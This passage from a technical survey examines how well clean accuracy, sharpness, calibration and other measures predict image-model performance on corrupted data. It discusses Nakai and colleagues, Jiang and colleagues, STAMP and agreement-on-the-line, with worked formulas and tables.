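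The models' clean accuracies range from 35% to 67%, which tends to raise the correlation, and the questions are not typical. Sui and colleagues started with 4,000 questions and kept those on which three small models changed their answers as the severity varied, with some allowance for variety of subject. Corruption therefore has more effect on these questions than it would on an ordinary set. It turned a right answer wrong in 12.0% of the comparisons and a wrong answer right in 4.8%. Their analysis suggests that many of these corrections are unstable, so a model's accuracy can stay steady while its individual answers change.

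The weak correlation between accuracy and robustness mentioned in the previous section comes from MMRobustBench, which uses seven sets of questions. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* cites MMRobustBench without saying how it defines robustness, and the paper's own experiment cannot show whether the two are related. It compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compressed to 4-bit precision, with the much smaller SmolVLM2-500M. Their clean accuracies on a standard question set were 55.6% and 47.8%, and both lost 3 points under blur. But the blur test used only 100 images, all of which both models had answered correctly beforehand, so their clean accuracies on those images were equal. With so few images, each 3-point loss also has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

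A vision-language model can also give stable answers because it makes little use of the image. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) tested for this in several models by training simple classifiers, called probes, on the visual features, on those features after conversion for the language component, and on the features used to produce the response. Corruption affected the visual features, but the effect did not fully reach the responses, which therefore looked more robust than they were. The paper connects this with its other finding that visual information reaches the responses poorly even on clean images.

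A tester can check whether a model is answering from general knowledge instead of the image by comparing its accuracy on questions that require a close look with its accuracy on questions that don't. For example, a model can answer "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana however corrupted the image is, so its score on that question doesn't measure how well it reads corrupted images. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) includes both kinds of question, applies many of its corruptions at low, middle and high severity, and measures how much each model relies on the image.

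## Ranking models by train-test gap, sharpness and calibration

Tuning one network can produce hundreds of trained versions that have almost equal clean accuracy but may still differ on unfamiliar images. The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns training errors into changes to the network's weights, can cause such a difference on its own. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) compared five optimisers on ten image and text datasets, with shifts such as new backgrounds and drawing styles. Among models matched by accuracy on familiar data, those trained with non-adaptive optimisers, which use one step size for every weight, did better after the shift in 11 of 12 tasks than those trained with adaptive ones such as Adam.

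Other properties of the trained network might reveal such a difference even though clean accuracy cannot. Researchers have proposed many generalisation measures based on a network's weights, gradients or confidence, and the ones in this section do not require corrupted images.

### What the measures compute

Nakai and colleagues computed 40 measures from the clean training data and grouped them into six families.

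| Family | Measures | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline and output | 5 | Number of weights, their overall size, training loss, spread of the predicted probabilities |
| Norm and margin | 10 | Size of the weights, their distance from their starting values, and the lead of the correct class's score over the next best |
| Sharpness | 12 | How much the training loss rises after a small change to the weights |
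| Optimisation | 5 | Size and variability of the gradients, the slopes that training follows |
| Information criteria | 3 | Penalties for complexity, taken from statistics |
| Calibration and confidence | 5 | Difference between how confident the network is and how often it is right |

Let θ be the network's weights, L the training loss (average cross-entropy), g the gradient of L with respect to θ on one batch of images, and ρ a small step length. The basic sharpness measure is

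sharpness = average over batches of [L(θ + ρg/‖g‖) - L(θ)]

The step goes in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Suppose the model has a single weight θ and the loss near its minimum is hθ²/2. A step of 0.05 away from the minimum raises the loss by 0.00125 if h is 1 and by 0.125 if h is 100. The usual argument for preferring the flatter minimum is that new data shift the loss surface a little, which raises the loss less where the surface is flat.

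A step of fixed length changes a network with small weights more than one with large weights, so several sharpness measures scale the step to the weights. The one that did best in Nakai and colleagues' selection test adds random noise to each layer's weights in proportion to their spread, takes the largest rise in loss over several tries, and multiplies it by ‖θ - θ₀‖/√d, where θ is the trained weights, θ₀ is the starting weights and d is the number of weights. This factor grows with how far the weights moved during training.

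The input-gradient norm measures sensitivity to the image instead of the weights:

input-gradient norm = average of ‖∇ₓL(x, y; θ)‖

where ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixel values of image x, and y is its label. If every pixel receives independent noise with standard deviation s, the loss changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of about s times this norm. That makes the measure a natural candidate for noisy images. But the approximation holds only for small changes, and even the mildest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C (s = 0.04) adds up to a distance of about 2.2 over the 3,072 values in an image.

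To compute expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the predictions into groups B by confidence, the probability that the network gives to its chosen class. Then

ECE = sum over groups of (|B|/N) × |accuracy in B - average confidence in B|

where |B| is the number of predictions in the group and N is the total. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 95% and 90% of them are right, while the other 40 have an average confidence of 70% and 75% are right. Both groups are off by 5 points, so the ECE is 0.05.

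Nakai and colleagues compute ECE on training images. If a network classifies all of these images correctly, accuracy is 1 in every confidence group, so ECE equals 1 minus the average confidence. The training loss is nearly equal to this, since -ln(p) is almost equal to 1 - p when the correct label's probability p is close to 1. ECE therefore adds little information beyond the training loss when a network fits its training data well.

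### Rank correlation within one setting

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) was the first large test of such measures, and it used only clean images. The team trained networks on CIFAR-10 with every combination of three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout (how often training switches off random units), learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and width. This gave 3⁷, or 2,187, networks. With repeats and a second dataset of house numbers, they trained more than 10,000.

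They stopped training each network when its loss reached 0.01 and discarded those that never did. Without this rule, some networks would have fitted the training data much better than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted the train-test gap. Even with the rule, small differences in training loss remained, and they correlated slightly and positively with the gap.

Jiang and colleagues calculated Kendall's tau between each measure and the generalisation gap. A positive tau means that networks with higher values of the measure tend to have larger gaps. But a measure can get a high tau over all the networks by tracking only one setting, such as depth. In their experiments, a hypothetical measure that ranked networks by depth, and ordered those of equal depth at random, would have reached a tau of 0.362.

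To fix this, they use the granulated score, Ψ. They compute tau within small groups of networks that differ in only one setting, then average over all the groups for each setting, and then over the seven settings. The depth-only measure has a Ψ of just 0.11. The table gives both scores for several real measures. The last row is a benchmark made by adding random errors to the true gap.

| Measure | Tau over all networks | Ψ |
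|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled to the weights | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Path norm (weight sizes combined along routes through the network) | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Training loss | 0.149 | 0.147 |
| Number of weights | -0.175 | -0.154 |
| Spectral bound (based on how much each layer can stretch its input) | -0.537 | -0.434 |
| True gap with random errors of about 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

Within these small groups, scaled sharpness ranked the networks about as well as the true gap would have if measured with errors of 2 points. A higher spectral bound was strongly associated with a smaller gap, although the bound comes from a mathematical theory in which higher values should mean worse generalisation. Sharpness ranked some groups much better than others, with an average tau of 0.762 among networks that differed in learning rate and 0.148 among those that differed in dropout.

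### Failures that an average can hide

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging. A theory of generalisation, they argue, is only as strong as its weakest part, so a test should look for the cases in which a measure fails. They call a pair of settings that differ in one respect, such as a depth of 2 against a depth of 3, an environment. They train ten networks with each of the two settings and compare them in pairs. The sign error is

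sign error = average of ½ × [1 - sign(G′ - G) × sign(C′ - C)]

where G and G′ are the generalisation gaps of the two networks and C and C′ are their values on the measure. It is the share of pairs that the measure puts in the wrong order, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and without ties, tau equals 1 minus twice the sign error.

Suppose a measure is always right in 95 environments and always wrong in five. Its average sign error is only 0.05. But if those five are the environments where depth changes, a developer who uses the measure to choose depth will pick the worse network every time.

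Dziugaite and colleagues tested 24 measures in more than 1.6 million comparisons and found that every measure was wrong for all the pairs in at least one environment. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, though some bounds based on the size of the weights grew with the amount of data while the train-test gap shrank. None reliably predicted the effect of depth. One of the better measures, related to sharpness, did well when depth changed from 3 to 4 but failed completely from 4 to 5.

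They also found that many comparisons had no clear difference in the gap to predict. Changing the width barely affected the gap, and only 328 of 4,000 width environments remained after they removed differences small enough to be due to chance. Jiang and colleagues had not filtered out such noise, which is one reason the two studies' averages are hard to compare.

A measure can work in one set of experiments and fail in another. For example, a linear classifier predicts from the sign of a weighted sum, so doubling all its weights doesn't change its answers, and the size of the weights cannot affect its accuracy directly. Yet small weights do go with good generalisation in a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to find the smallest weights that separate the training classes by a fixed margin, because small weights are a sign that the classes lie far apart. Rescaling the weights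 after training removes this relation.

Judging a measure by its worst result across several hundred environments is harsh for someone who only wants a useful guide. Dziugaite and colleagues were testing theories, and they report averages and 90th percentiles as well as worst cases. A developer needs to know whether a measure works for the settings being compared, and neither the overall average nor the worst case shows this. *Position* (2025) still describes many generalisation measures for deep networks as fragile.

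### Correlations with the corrupted gap

Nakai and colleagues extended these tests to corrupted images. They trained three convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10: a three-layer SimpleCNN, ResNetV2-32, and Network-in-Network (NiN), which is close to the design Jiang and colleagues used. They varied the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, dropout, weight decay, random seed and, for NiN, depth and width, which produced almost 13,000 finished runs. They then measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and on the frame sequences of CIFAR-10-P.

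These results may apply mostly to noise. The main CIFAR-10-P correlations use only Gaussian noise at severity 3, and both targets in one later experiment are Gaussian noise. The paper does not say whether its CIFAR-10-C score averages all 15 corruption types. The corruption type matters because clean accuracy predicts accuracy in fog far better than accuracy under noise.

The table shows the average Ψ of each family, first for the generalisation gap and then for the train-to-corrupted gap on CIFAR-10-C.

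| Family | SimpleCNN | ResNetV2-32 | NiN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration and confidence | -0.005, 0.044 | 0.062, 0.092 | -0.016, 0.355 |
| Sharpness | 0.054, 0.034 | 0.126, 0.101 | -0.016, 0.172 |
| Optimisation | 0.006, 0.043 | 0.064, 0.108 | -0.086, 0.237 |
| Information criteria | -0.031, 0.026 | 0.007, 0.062 | -0.085, 0.133 |
| Norm and margin | -0.055, 0.002 | 0.070, 0.029 | -0.048, -0.037 |
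| Baseline and output | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.008, 0.016 | -0.013, -0.113 |

In NiN, calibration measures had no relation to the generalisation gap but a clear one to the train-to-corrupted gap, with a Ψ of 0.355 (the bootstrap interval, from repeatedly resampling the results, was 0.317 to 0.392). Researchers testing only clean images would have rejected these measures. Without ties, a Ψ of 0.355 means that a measure orders 68% of pairs correctly. In the other two networks, Ψ was 0.044 and 0.092, which correspond to 52% and 55% of pairs, little better than chance.

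The clean results for NiN are far below those of Jiang and colleagues. The basic sharpness measure has a Ψ of -0.04 with the generalisation gap here, while their versions of sharpness reached 0.4 to 0.5 on a similar network. The stopping rule may explain part of this. Nakai and colleagues trained every network for 100 passes through the data, whatever its loss, so some runs fit the training images less well than others. A poorly fitted run has a high training loss and often a small generalisation gap, since its training accuracy is also low. This would make the correlation between training loss and the gap negative, and training loss does have a Ψ of -0.18 in NiN. The same effect would lower Ψ for any measure that rises with training loss, as ECE does.

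### Removing training accuracy from the target

The train-to-corrupted gap includes the generalisation gap, so Nakai and colleagues repeated the analysis with the clean-to-corrupted drop. The table gives tau for each network on CIFAR-10-C, computed over all its runs.

| Measure and target | SimpleCNN | ResNetV2-32 | NiN | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, train-to-corrupted gap | 0.315 | 0.302 | 0.252 | 0.290 |
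| Sharpness, clean-to-corrupted drop | 0.235 | -0.334 | 0.298 | 0.066 |
| Input-gradient norm, train-to-corrupted gap | 0.143 | 0.285 | 0.205 | 0.211 |
| Input-gradient norm, clean-to-corrupted drop | 0.119 | -0.236 | 0.369 | 0.084 |
| ECE, train-to-corrupted gap | 0.050 | 0.211 | 0.170 | 0.144 |
| ECE, clean-to-corrupted drop | 0.038 | -0.309 | 0.342 | 0.024 |

For sharpness, the pooled tau falls from 0.290 to 0.066. The paper describes the signal as generally weaker for this target, but the pooled figure obscures opposite results in two architectures. In NiN, all three measures are more closely related to the drop than to the train-to-corrupted gap. In ResNetV2-32, the relation reverses, and sharper networks lose less accuracy to corruption.

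A likely reason for the reversal is that the sharper ResNets are less accurate on clean images. Their sharpness has a tau of 0.451 with the generalisation gap, and a network with low clean accuracy has less accuracy to lose on corrupted images, as AlexNet did compared with ResNet-50. As sharpness rises, the generalisation gap therefore grows while the drop from clean to corrupted accuracy shrinks, and the sum of the two still rises.

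Sharpness can still be useful for choosing a ResNet, because a small train-to-corrupted gap means high corrupted accuracy among candidates with nearly the same training accuracy. But because of the reversal, a developer learns little about corruption from sharpness beyond what the clean test shows. Sharpness may add some information for NiN and SimpleCNN.

### Learning rate and weight decay

Nakai and colleagues also calculated sign errors, to see whether the measures work for the comparisons that developers make. They give each pair of runs a weight that depends on how clearly the two gaps differ:

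weight = max{0, (1 - 2 exp(-2n(D/2)²))² - 0.5}

where D is the difference between the gaps and n is the number of test images. With 10,000 images, a difference of one point has no weight and a difference of three points has a weight of 0.46. Taken literally, the formula also gives some weight to differences below about 0.6 points, which is presumably a slip, since these are the pairs that a noise filter should remove.

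For NiN on CIFAR-10-C, many measures had an average sign error near or above 0.5 among runs that differed in learning rate. Among runs that differed in weight decay, a wider range of measures had lower errors, including calibration measures, information criteria and several kinds of sharpness.

The contrast is clearest for the drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted images. The table gives the average tau on CIFAR-10-C among runs that differ only in the named setting.

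| Measure and network | Learning rate | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, SimpleCNN | 0.126 | 0.066 |
| Sharpness, ResNetV2-32 | -0.520 | 0.330 |
| Sharpness, NiN | 0.151 | 0.355 |
| ECE, SimpleCNN | 0.025 | 0.076 |
| ECE, ResNetV2-32 | -0.456 | 0.313 |
| ECE, NiN | 0.048 | 0.394 |

If there are no ties, sharpness correctly orders about two thirds of the ResNet pairs when weight decay varies, but only about a quarter when the learning rate varies. A developer who confirmed that sharpness works for weight decay and then used it to choose a learning rate would usually pick the network with the larger drop.

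Jiang and colleagues had warned of one way this can happen. A setting may change both the measure and the gap even if the measure does not influence the gap. The two then move together when that setting varies, but they may be related differently, or not at all, when another setting varies.

### From correlation to choosing one model

Someone who has to pick a single network does not need the whole ranking to be right. Nakai and colleagues therefore ran a selection test. They pick the run with the best value on a measure and compare its train-to-corrupted gap with the smallest and largest gaps among the candidates:

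normalised regret = (gap of the chosen run - smallest gap) / (largest gap - smallest gap)

A value of 0 means that the run selected using the measure has the smallest gap, and 1 means that it has the largest. An example with four invented models illustrates how this value can disagree with Kendall's tau.

| Model | Training accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Train-to-corrupted gap | Sharpness | Input-gradient norm |
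|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 100% | 74% | 26 points | 0.3 | 4 |
| L | 100% | 70% | 30 points | 0.1 | 3 |
| M | 100% | 66% | 34 points | 0.4 | 2 |
| N | 90% | 68% | 22 points | 0.2 | 1 |

Sharpness ranks four of the six pairs in the same order as the gap and two in the opposite order (K with L, and L with N), so tau is (4 - 2)/6, or 0.33. But choosing the least sharp model, L, gives a normalised regret of (30 - 22)/(34 - 22), or 0.67, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from a random choice. For the input-gradient norm, three pairs agree and three disagree, so tau is zero. But N has both the lowest norm and the smallest gap, so choosing the model with the lowest norm gives zero regret.

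In the real test, each set of candidates contained runs of one network from one search over settings, with either CIFAR-10-C or CIFAR-10-P as the target. The main analysis includes only runs with a training loss of at most 0.01, which leaves about three quarters of the runs, in 26 sets. The table gives the average normalised regret with 95% bootstrap intervals, both with this limit and without it (28 sets).

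| Choose the run with | Regret, loss at most 0.01 | Regret, all finished runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest sharpness × distance from start | 0.132 (0.084–0.188) | 0.071 (0.038–0.114) |
| Lowest input-gradient norm | 0.135 (0.088–0.189) | 0.144 (0.060–0.253) |
| Lowest basic sharpness | 0.144 (0.097–0.196) | 0.243 (0.150–0.343) |
| Highest clean validation accuracy | 0.178 (0.111–0.255) | 0.300 (0.210–0.398) |
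| Lowest training loss | 0.195 (0.122–0.275) | 0.292 (0.196–0.395) |
| Lowest ECE | 0.206 (0.138–0.283) | 0.286 (0.190–0.389) |
| Random choice | 0.394 (0.360–0.426) | 0.478 (0.424–0.530) |
| Lowest clean validation loss | 0.435 (0.302–0.573) | 0.370 (0.276–0.467) |

Sharpness and the input-gradient norm rank highest when the limit on training loss is applied, and both are clearly better than chance. If the gaps in a set ranged from 20 to 40 points, a regret of 0.132 would mean a gap 2.6 points above the smallest.

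Their lead over clean validation accuracy is much less certain. A training loss of at most 0.01 keeps training accuracy above 98.5%, so choosing the highest validation accuracy is nearly the same as choosing the smallest train-test gap. Choosing by validation accuracy had a regret of 0.178, with an interval that overlaps heavily with the leaders' intervals. It picked a run from the best fifth of the candidates in 15 of the 26 sets, as often as the best sharpness measure did. On CIFAR-10-C alone, the regrets were 0.160 for that sharpness measure and 0.170 for clean validation accuracy.

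The intervals are also too narrow, because the bootstrap treats the sets as independent when many share a network, a search or the same trained runs. The leading measure is the best of 40, so some of its lead is due to luck. Nakai and colleagues call the ranking exploratory.

Clean validation loss did no better than random choice, although it comes from the same images as clean validation accuracy. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily, which probably explains the difference. Suppose one network gets 95% of images right, giving the correct class a probability of 0.99 when it is right and 0.001 when it is wrong. Its loss is about 0.35. A less accurate network can have a lower loss. If it gets 90% right and gives the correct class 0.9 when it is right and 0.1 when it is wrong, its loss is about 0.33.

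Results also differed between networks. For NiN, the calibration measures had an average regret of 0.136, compared with 0.425 for random choice. For ResNetV2-32, no family of measures did much better than random choice. The best family, the optimisation measures, had an average regret of 0.307, compared with 0.364 for random choice.

Nakai and colleagues tested each severity of CIFAR-10-C separately. Clean validation accuracy had a regret of 0.129 at severity 1 and 0.365 at severity 5, while basic sharpness had a regret of 0.138 at severity 1 and 0.103 at severity 5. This would make sense if mildly corrupted images are nearly clean, but there were only five candidate sets at severity 1 and four at severity 5.

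### The limit on training loss

Nakai and colleagues did not fix the training-loss limit of 0.01 before the analysis. Training loss is also one of the measures they test, and the limit restricts how much it can vary. With limits of 0.005 and 0.02, their comparisons of calibration measures with other families led to much the same conclusions. Removing the limit had a larger effect, lowering the regret of the best sharpness measure to 0.071 and raising that of clean validation accuracy to 0.300, so that their intervals no longer overlapped.

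This is weaker evidence for sharpness than it looks, because the extra runs fit the training data poorly, and such runs can have small gaps simply because they are also inaccurate on the training images. A program that answers "frog" for every image has no train-to-corrupted gap, and its sharpness is zero because small changes to its weights would not alter its answer. Selecting it by sharpness would give zero regret, while selecting by clean validation accuracy would rule it out and score worse. It is unknown how many of the chosen runs resembled this program, and the test does not distinguish such runs from robust networks.

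The limit also affects the study's conclusions about calibration. To test whether ECE contains information beyond training loss and training accuracy, Nakai and colleagues removed the part of it that those two numbers predict. The remainder still correlated weakly with the train-to-corrupted gap. Under the limit, choosing a run by this remainder gave a regret of 0.307, against 0.206 for ordinary ECE, but without the limit the remainder did better. Training loss did slightly better than ECE under the limit, as expected if the two are nearly the same quantity in well-fitted networks.

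### A small gap and a high corrupted accuracy

Because the selection test rewards a small gap, a perfect selector would choose model N in the invented example, even though K correctly classifies six more of every hundred corrupted images. The limit on training loss would exclude N, and it keeps the ranking by gap close to the ranking by corrupted accuracy. The left column of regrets is therefore reasonable evidence about choosing a network that is accurate on corrupted images, but the right column is poor evidence. Nakai and colleagues say the test does not establish how well the measures select for corrupted accuracy, and they leave that question to future work.

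Nakai and colleagues tested whether the measure that works best on one corrupted dataset with known labels also works on another, using Gaussian noise from CIFAR-10-C and from CIFAR-10-P. The best measure on CIFAR-10-C had an average regret of 0.196 on CIFAR-10-P, and the reverse transfer gave 0.274. Both are better than random choice (0.377 and 0.421), but measures chosen for their performance on the clean gap did at least as well (0.159 and 0.207). Since both targets were Gaussian noise, this was an easy test of transfer, and going from noise to fog would probably be harder.

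When the target was the clean-to-corrupted drop, the measures selected this way had regrets of 0.461 and 0.567 in ResNetV2-32, consistent with the reversed correlations for that network. The study does not compare these measures with methods that use unlabelled corrupted images, which the next section covers.

All of this evidence comes from three convolutional networks on 32-by-32-pixel images. Nakai and colleagues do not claim that the same measures would work best for transformers, larger datasets or networks trained with heavy augmentation. The omission of augmentation is especially important because it has a large effect on corrupted accuracy, and a shortlist of modern networks is likely to include models trained with different kinds of it.

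## Estimating corrupted performance without corrupted labels

Sharpness and calibration were at best slightly better than clean validation accuracy for choosing a network for corrupted images. Other methods use a model's outputs or internal features, and some also use unlabelled corrupted images. Operators can often collect such images cheaply, since a camera that has run through one winter has thousands of snowy pictures, but labelling them is expensive. Simulated corruptions need no new labelling, so the methods that use unlabelled images are most useful for damage that software imitates poorly. Researchers test them mainly on benchmarks, however, where they can check the estimates against known labels.

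| Method | Needs, besides the trained models | Gives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output differences within and between classes | Labelled clean images | An order | Same order for every corruption |
| Geometry of internal features | Labelled clean images | An order | Predicts accuracy on new classes better than under corruption |
| Agreement between models | Labelled clean and unlabelled corrupted images | An accuracy | Clean and corrupted agreement may not form a line |
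| Confidence above a threshold | Labelled clean and unlabelled corrupted images | An accuracy | Confident mistakes |
| Spread of answers over the classes | Unlabelled corrupted images | An order, or an accuracy after fitting a line | Unequal class frequencies |
| Stability when the image is rotated or loses its colour | Unlabelled images | An order | Stable wrong answers |

### Output differences within and between classes

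*STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) starts from the idea that a robust model should respond similarly to different pictures of the same thing. For ImageNet models, the method has four steps.

1. Choose a temperature, a number that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities, so that the probabilities fit 2,000 clean images as well as possible.
2. Draw 2,000 pairs of other clean images from the same class and 2,000 pairs from different classes.
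3. For each pair, calculate the squared distance between the model's two lists of class probabilities.
4. Average the distances for each kind of pair and calculate

STAMP = 1 - (average distance within classes) / (average distance between classes)

Suppose a model with three classes gives two cat pictures the probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and a truck picture (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The squared distance is 0.08 between the two cats and 0.98 between the first cat and the truck. If these were typical pairs, STAMP would be 1 - 0.08/0.98, or about 0.92. The score estimates how much of the variation in a model's outputs comes from differences between classes.

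Across 27 ImageNet models, the Spearman correlation between STAMP and accuracy on ImageNet-C was 0.905. By corruption type, it ranged from 0.756 for contrast to 0.929 for brightness, and it was about 0.89 for all three kinds of noise. Computing the score takes about 12 seconds per model.

The result is only a ranking. Mahbub and Biswas also derive an approximate upper limit on the error after a shift, whose first term is 4 × (1 - STAMP)/STAMP. This term reaches 100% at a STAMP of 0.8, so an engineer can't use the formula to determine whether a model will reach a required accuracy.

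### Partial correlation as a test of added value

STAMP could correlate highly with corrupted accuracy simply because it measures clean accuracy in another way. Suppose a model always puts all its probability on one class, classifies a fraction a of each class correctly, and spreads its mistakes so widely that two wrong answers rarely match. Two images of the same class then get the same output only if the model is right on both, which has probability a². Images from different classes almost never get the same output. STAMP is therefore about a², or 0.64 for a model with 80% clean accuracy, and it ranks such models as clean accuracy does. It can rank real models differently because they spread their probabilities over several classes.

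Partial correlation, which removes the part of a relation that a third quantity explains, tests whether the score adds anything. Let r(S, C) be the correlation of STAMP with corrupted accuracy, r(S, A) its correlation with clean accuracy, and r(A, C) the correlation between the two accuracies. Then

partial correlation = [r(S, C) - r(S, A) × r(A, C)] / √[(1 - r(S, A)²)(1 - r(A, C)²)]

Suppose clean accuracy had a correlation of 0.95 with both STAMP and corrupted accuracy. If STAMP were only a noisy copy of clean accuracy, its correlation with corrupted accuracy would be 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025. That is almost the reported 0.905, yet the partial correlation controlling for clean accuracy would be zero, and STAMP would add nothing for someone who already has the clean scores.

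Mahbub and Biswas report a partial correlation of 0.662 for ImageNet-C. Its square is 0.44, so STAMP accounts for a little under half of the variation in the models' ranks that clean accuracy leaves unexplained. This gain is substantial but uncertain, because the sample has only 27 models. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.37 to 0.84 for the correlation, and even that interval assumes the models are independent, though many belong to the same families. Mahbub and Biswas do not give partial correlations by corruption type, so it is unclear whether STAMP adds more for noise, where clean accuracy predicts least well, or for brightness, where it already predicts well.

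ImageNet-C also had the lowest partial correlation of the five natural-image tests. The highest was 0.949, for ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds.

In a second experiment, they ranked 44 chest X-ray models by predicted performance on four outside datasets. STAMP had an average correlation of 0.715, compared with 0.380 and 0.320 for two methods that used unlabelled images from the new sources. But the models' ordinary test scores at the original source had a slightly higher correlation than STAMP, at 0.727. X-rays from another hospital also pose a different problem from blur or noise, so this comparison does not show that STAMP would beat the same two methods on ImageNet-C.

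STAMP can fail when a model is so confident that its outputs hardly vary in strength, which happened with two of the X-ray models. A program that answers "frog" for every image has no output differences, and the formula, which includes a tiny constant to avoid division by zero, gives it a perfect score of 1. Mahbub and Biswas treat such constant outputs as a known failure. STAMP also never uses a corrupted image, so it ranks the models in the same order for fog as for noise, and no correction can remove this limit. Training with noise helps a network under shot noise but harms it under contrast changes, so no single order can be right for both.

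### The geometry of internal representations

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked at the features in a network's last layer before the classifier. The features of all images in one class form a cloud of points, and the shape of this cloud may indicate how the network will behave on new data. One simple measure of shape is the participation ratio:

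participation ratio = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

where each λ is the variance of the cloud along one of its main directions. If a cloud has equal variance in four directions and none in any other, the ratio is 4. If the four variances are 10, 1, 1 and 1, it is 169/103, or 1.6, because most of the variation lies along one line. Chou and colleagues also used an effective dimension, which gives more weight to the points that matter for separating the classes, and a utility score, which falls when a network compresses a class without making it easier to separate from others.

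The team trained five types of network on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, weight decays and random seeds. All had training accuracy above 99% and clean accuracy between 88% and 95%. In the first test, the team froze each network's features, trained a new linear classifier on them for CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes, and measured its accuracy. Networks with higher effective dimension and utility did better, while clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was a weak and inconsistent predictor of accuracy on CIFAR-100.

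On corrupted images, by contrast, clean test accuracy was the strongest predictor, although Chou and colleagues note that it did not always work. They tested six corruption types from CIFAR-10-C: Gaussian noise, fog, brightness, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression. The patterns in the geometric measures varied by corruption type.

A likely reason is that a new classifier can use variation within a class that didn't matter for the old labels, such as differences between dog breeds. Corruption tests keep the original classifier, so the same variation may not help. Clean accuracy was also the strongest predictor tested, but that doesn't make it a good one, especially for Gaussian noise.

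Chou and colleagues compared pairs of published weights for the same ImageNet architectures and predicted which would do better on nine other datasets with new classes. The geometric measures were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%, while clean accuracy was right in only 37%. This result does not support a general rule of preferring high-dimensional features over clean accuracy, because the same study found clean accuracy more useful for corrupted images.

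### Agreement between pairs of models

Unlabelled corrupted images can be used to estimate accuracy under a particular kind of damage. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) use them to estimate the line relating clean and corrupted accuracy. Their method relies on agreement, the share of images to which two models give the same answer, whether right or wrong.

1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled clean images.
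2. For every pair of models, measure agreement on the clean images and on the unlabelled corrupted ones.
3. Convert the agreements to probits and fit a line, with one point per pair.
4. Check R-squared. A low value is a warning that clean and corrupted accuracy may not form a line either.
5. If the fit is good, use its slope and intercept to convert each model's clean accuracy into a predicted corrupted accuracy.

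Here is an invented example with three models and foggy images.

| Pair | Clean agreement | Agreement in fog | Both in probits |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 95% | 88% | 1.645, 1.175 |
| X and Z | 92% | 84% | 1.405, 0.994 |
| Y and Z | 88% | 78% | 1.175, 0.772 |

The least-squares line through these three points is

probit of agreement in fog = -0.23 + 0.86 × probit of clean agreement

If model X has a clean accuracy of 95%, its probit is 1.645, and the line gives -0.23 + 0.86 × 1.645, or 1.18, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of 88.2% in fog.

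Baek and colleagues call this simple version ALine-S. It can estimate corrupted accuracy, but it ranks the models in the same order as clean accuracy whenever the slope is positive. Someone choosing from a shortlist therefore learns nothing from it beyond the clean scores, except through the check in step 4.

Their refined version, ALine-D, also uses how each pair behaves. Write s for a model's clean accuracy in probits, c for its unknown corrupted accuracy, g and g′ for a pair's clean and corrupted agreement, and a for the slope. Each pair (j, k) gives one equation:

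(cⱼ + cₖ)/2 = g′ + a × [(sⱼ + sₖ)/2 - g]

Three models give three equations for three unknowns. With more models, the equations outnumber the unknowns, and the method fits them by least squares. If Y and Z have clean accuracies of 93% and 90%, the two versions predict the following.

| Model | Clean accuracy | ALine-S, fog | ALine-D, fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| Y | 93% | 85.0% | 84.3% |
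| Z | 90% | 80.8% | 81.3% |

On foggy images, X and Z agree slightly more often than the line predicts, while both pairs that include Y agree slightly less often. ALine-D therefore raises its accuracy estimates for X and Z and lowers its estimate for Y. If the models were closer in clean accuracy, such adjustments could change their estimated ranking.

### When the agreement line is a warning

The method depends on the two lines having nearly the same slope and intercept. The table gives some of Baek and colleagues' fits, each as slope, intercept and R-squared. Camelyon17 and iWildCam are the tissue slides and wildlife photographs from the earlier section on fitted lines.

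| Shift | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.834, -0.228, 0.995 | 0.870, -0.239, 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 0.762, -0.289, 0.974 | 0.766, -0.266, 0.974 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (re-collected test images) | 0.768, -0.287, 0.999 | 0.839, -0.226, 0.996 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373, 0.046, 0.263 | 0.381, 0.075, 0.226 |
| iWildCam | 0.700, -0.037, 0.738 | 0.411, -0.094, 0.424 |

For a network with 95% clean accuracy, the agreement line for fog predicts 88.3% and the accuracy line predicts 87.4%, a difference of about one point. For Camelyon17, agreement has an R-squared of only 0.226, so a tester could have seen that clean accuracy was a poor guide there without any labels from the new hospital.

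Baek and colleagues call an R-squared of at least 0.95 strong and one of at most 0.75 weak, but they chose these limits only to sort their eight main shifts. Between the limits, the accuracy and agreement lines gradually become more alike as R-squared rises. They also repeated Miller and colleagues' experiment with two kinds of Gaussian noise. As with accuracy, the agreement trend was stronger for noise that matched the covariance of the images than for white noise. The 2023 study of test-time adaptation found that adapting the networks to the corrupted images strengthens both lines.

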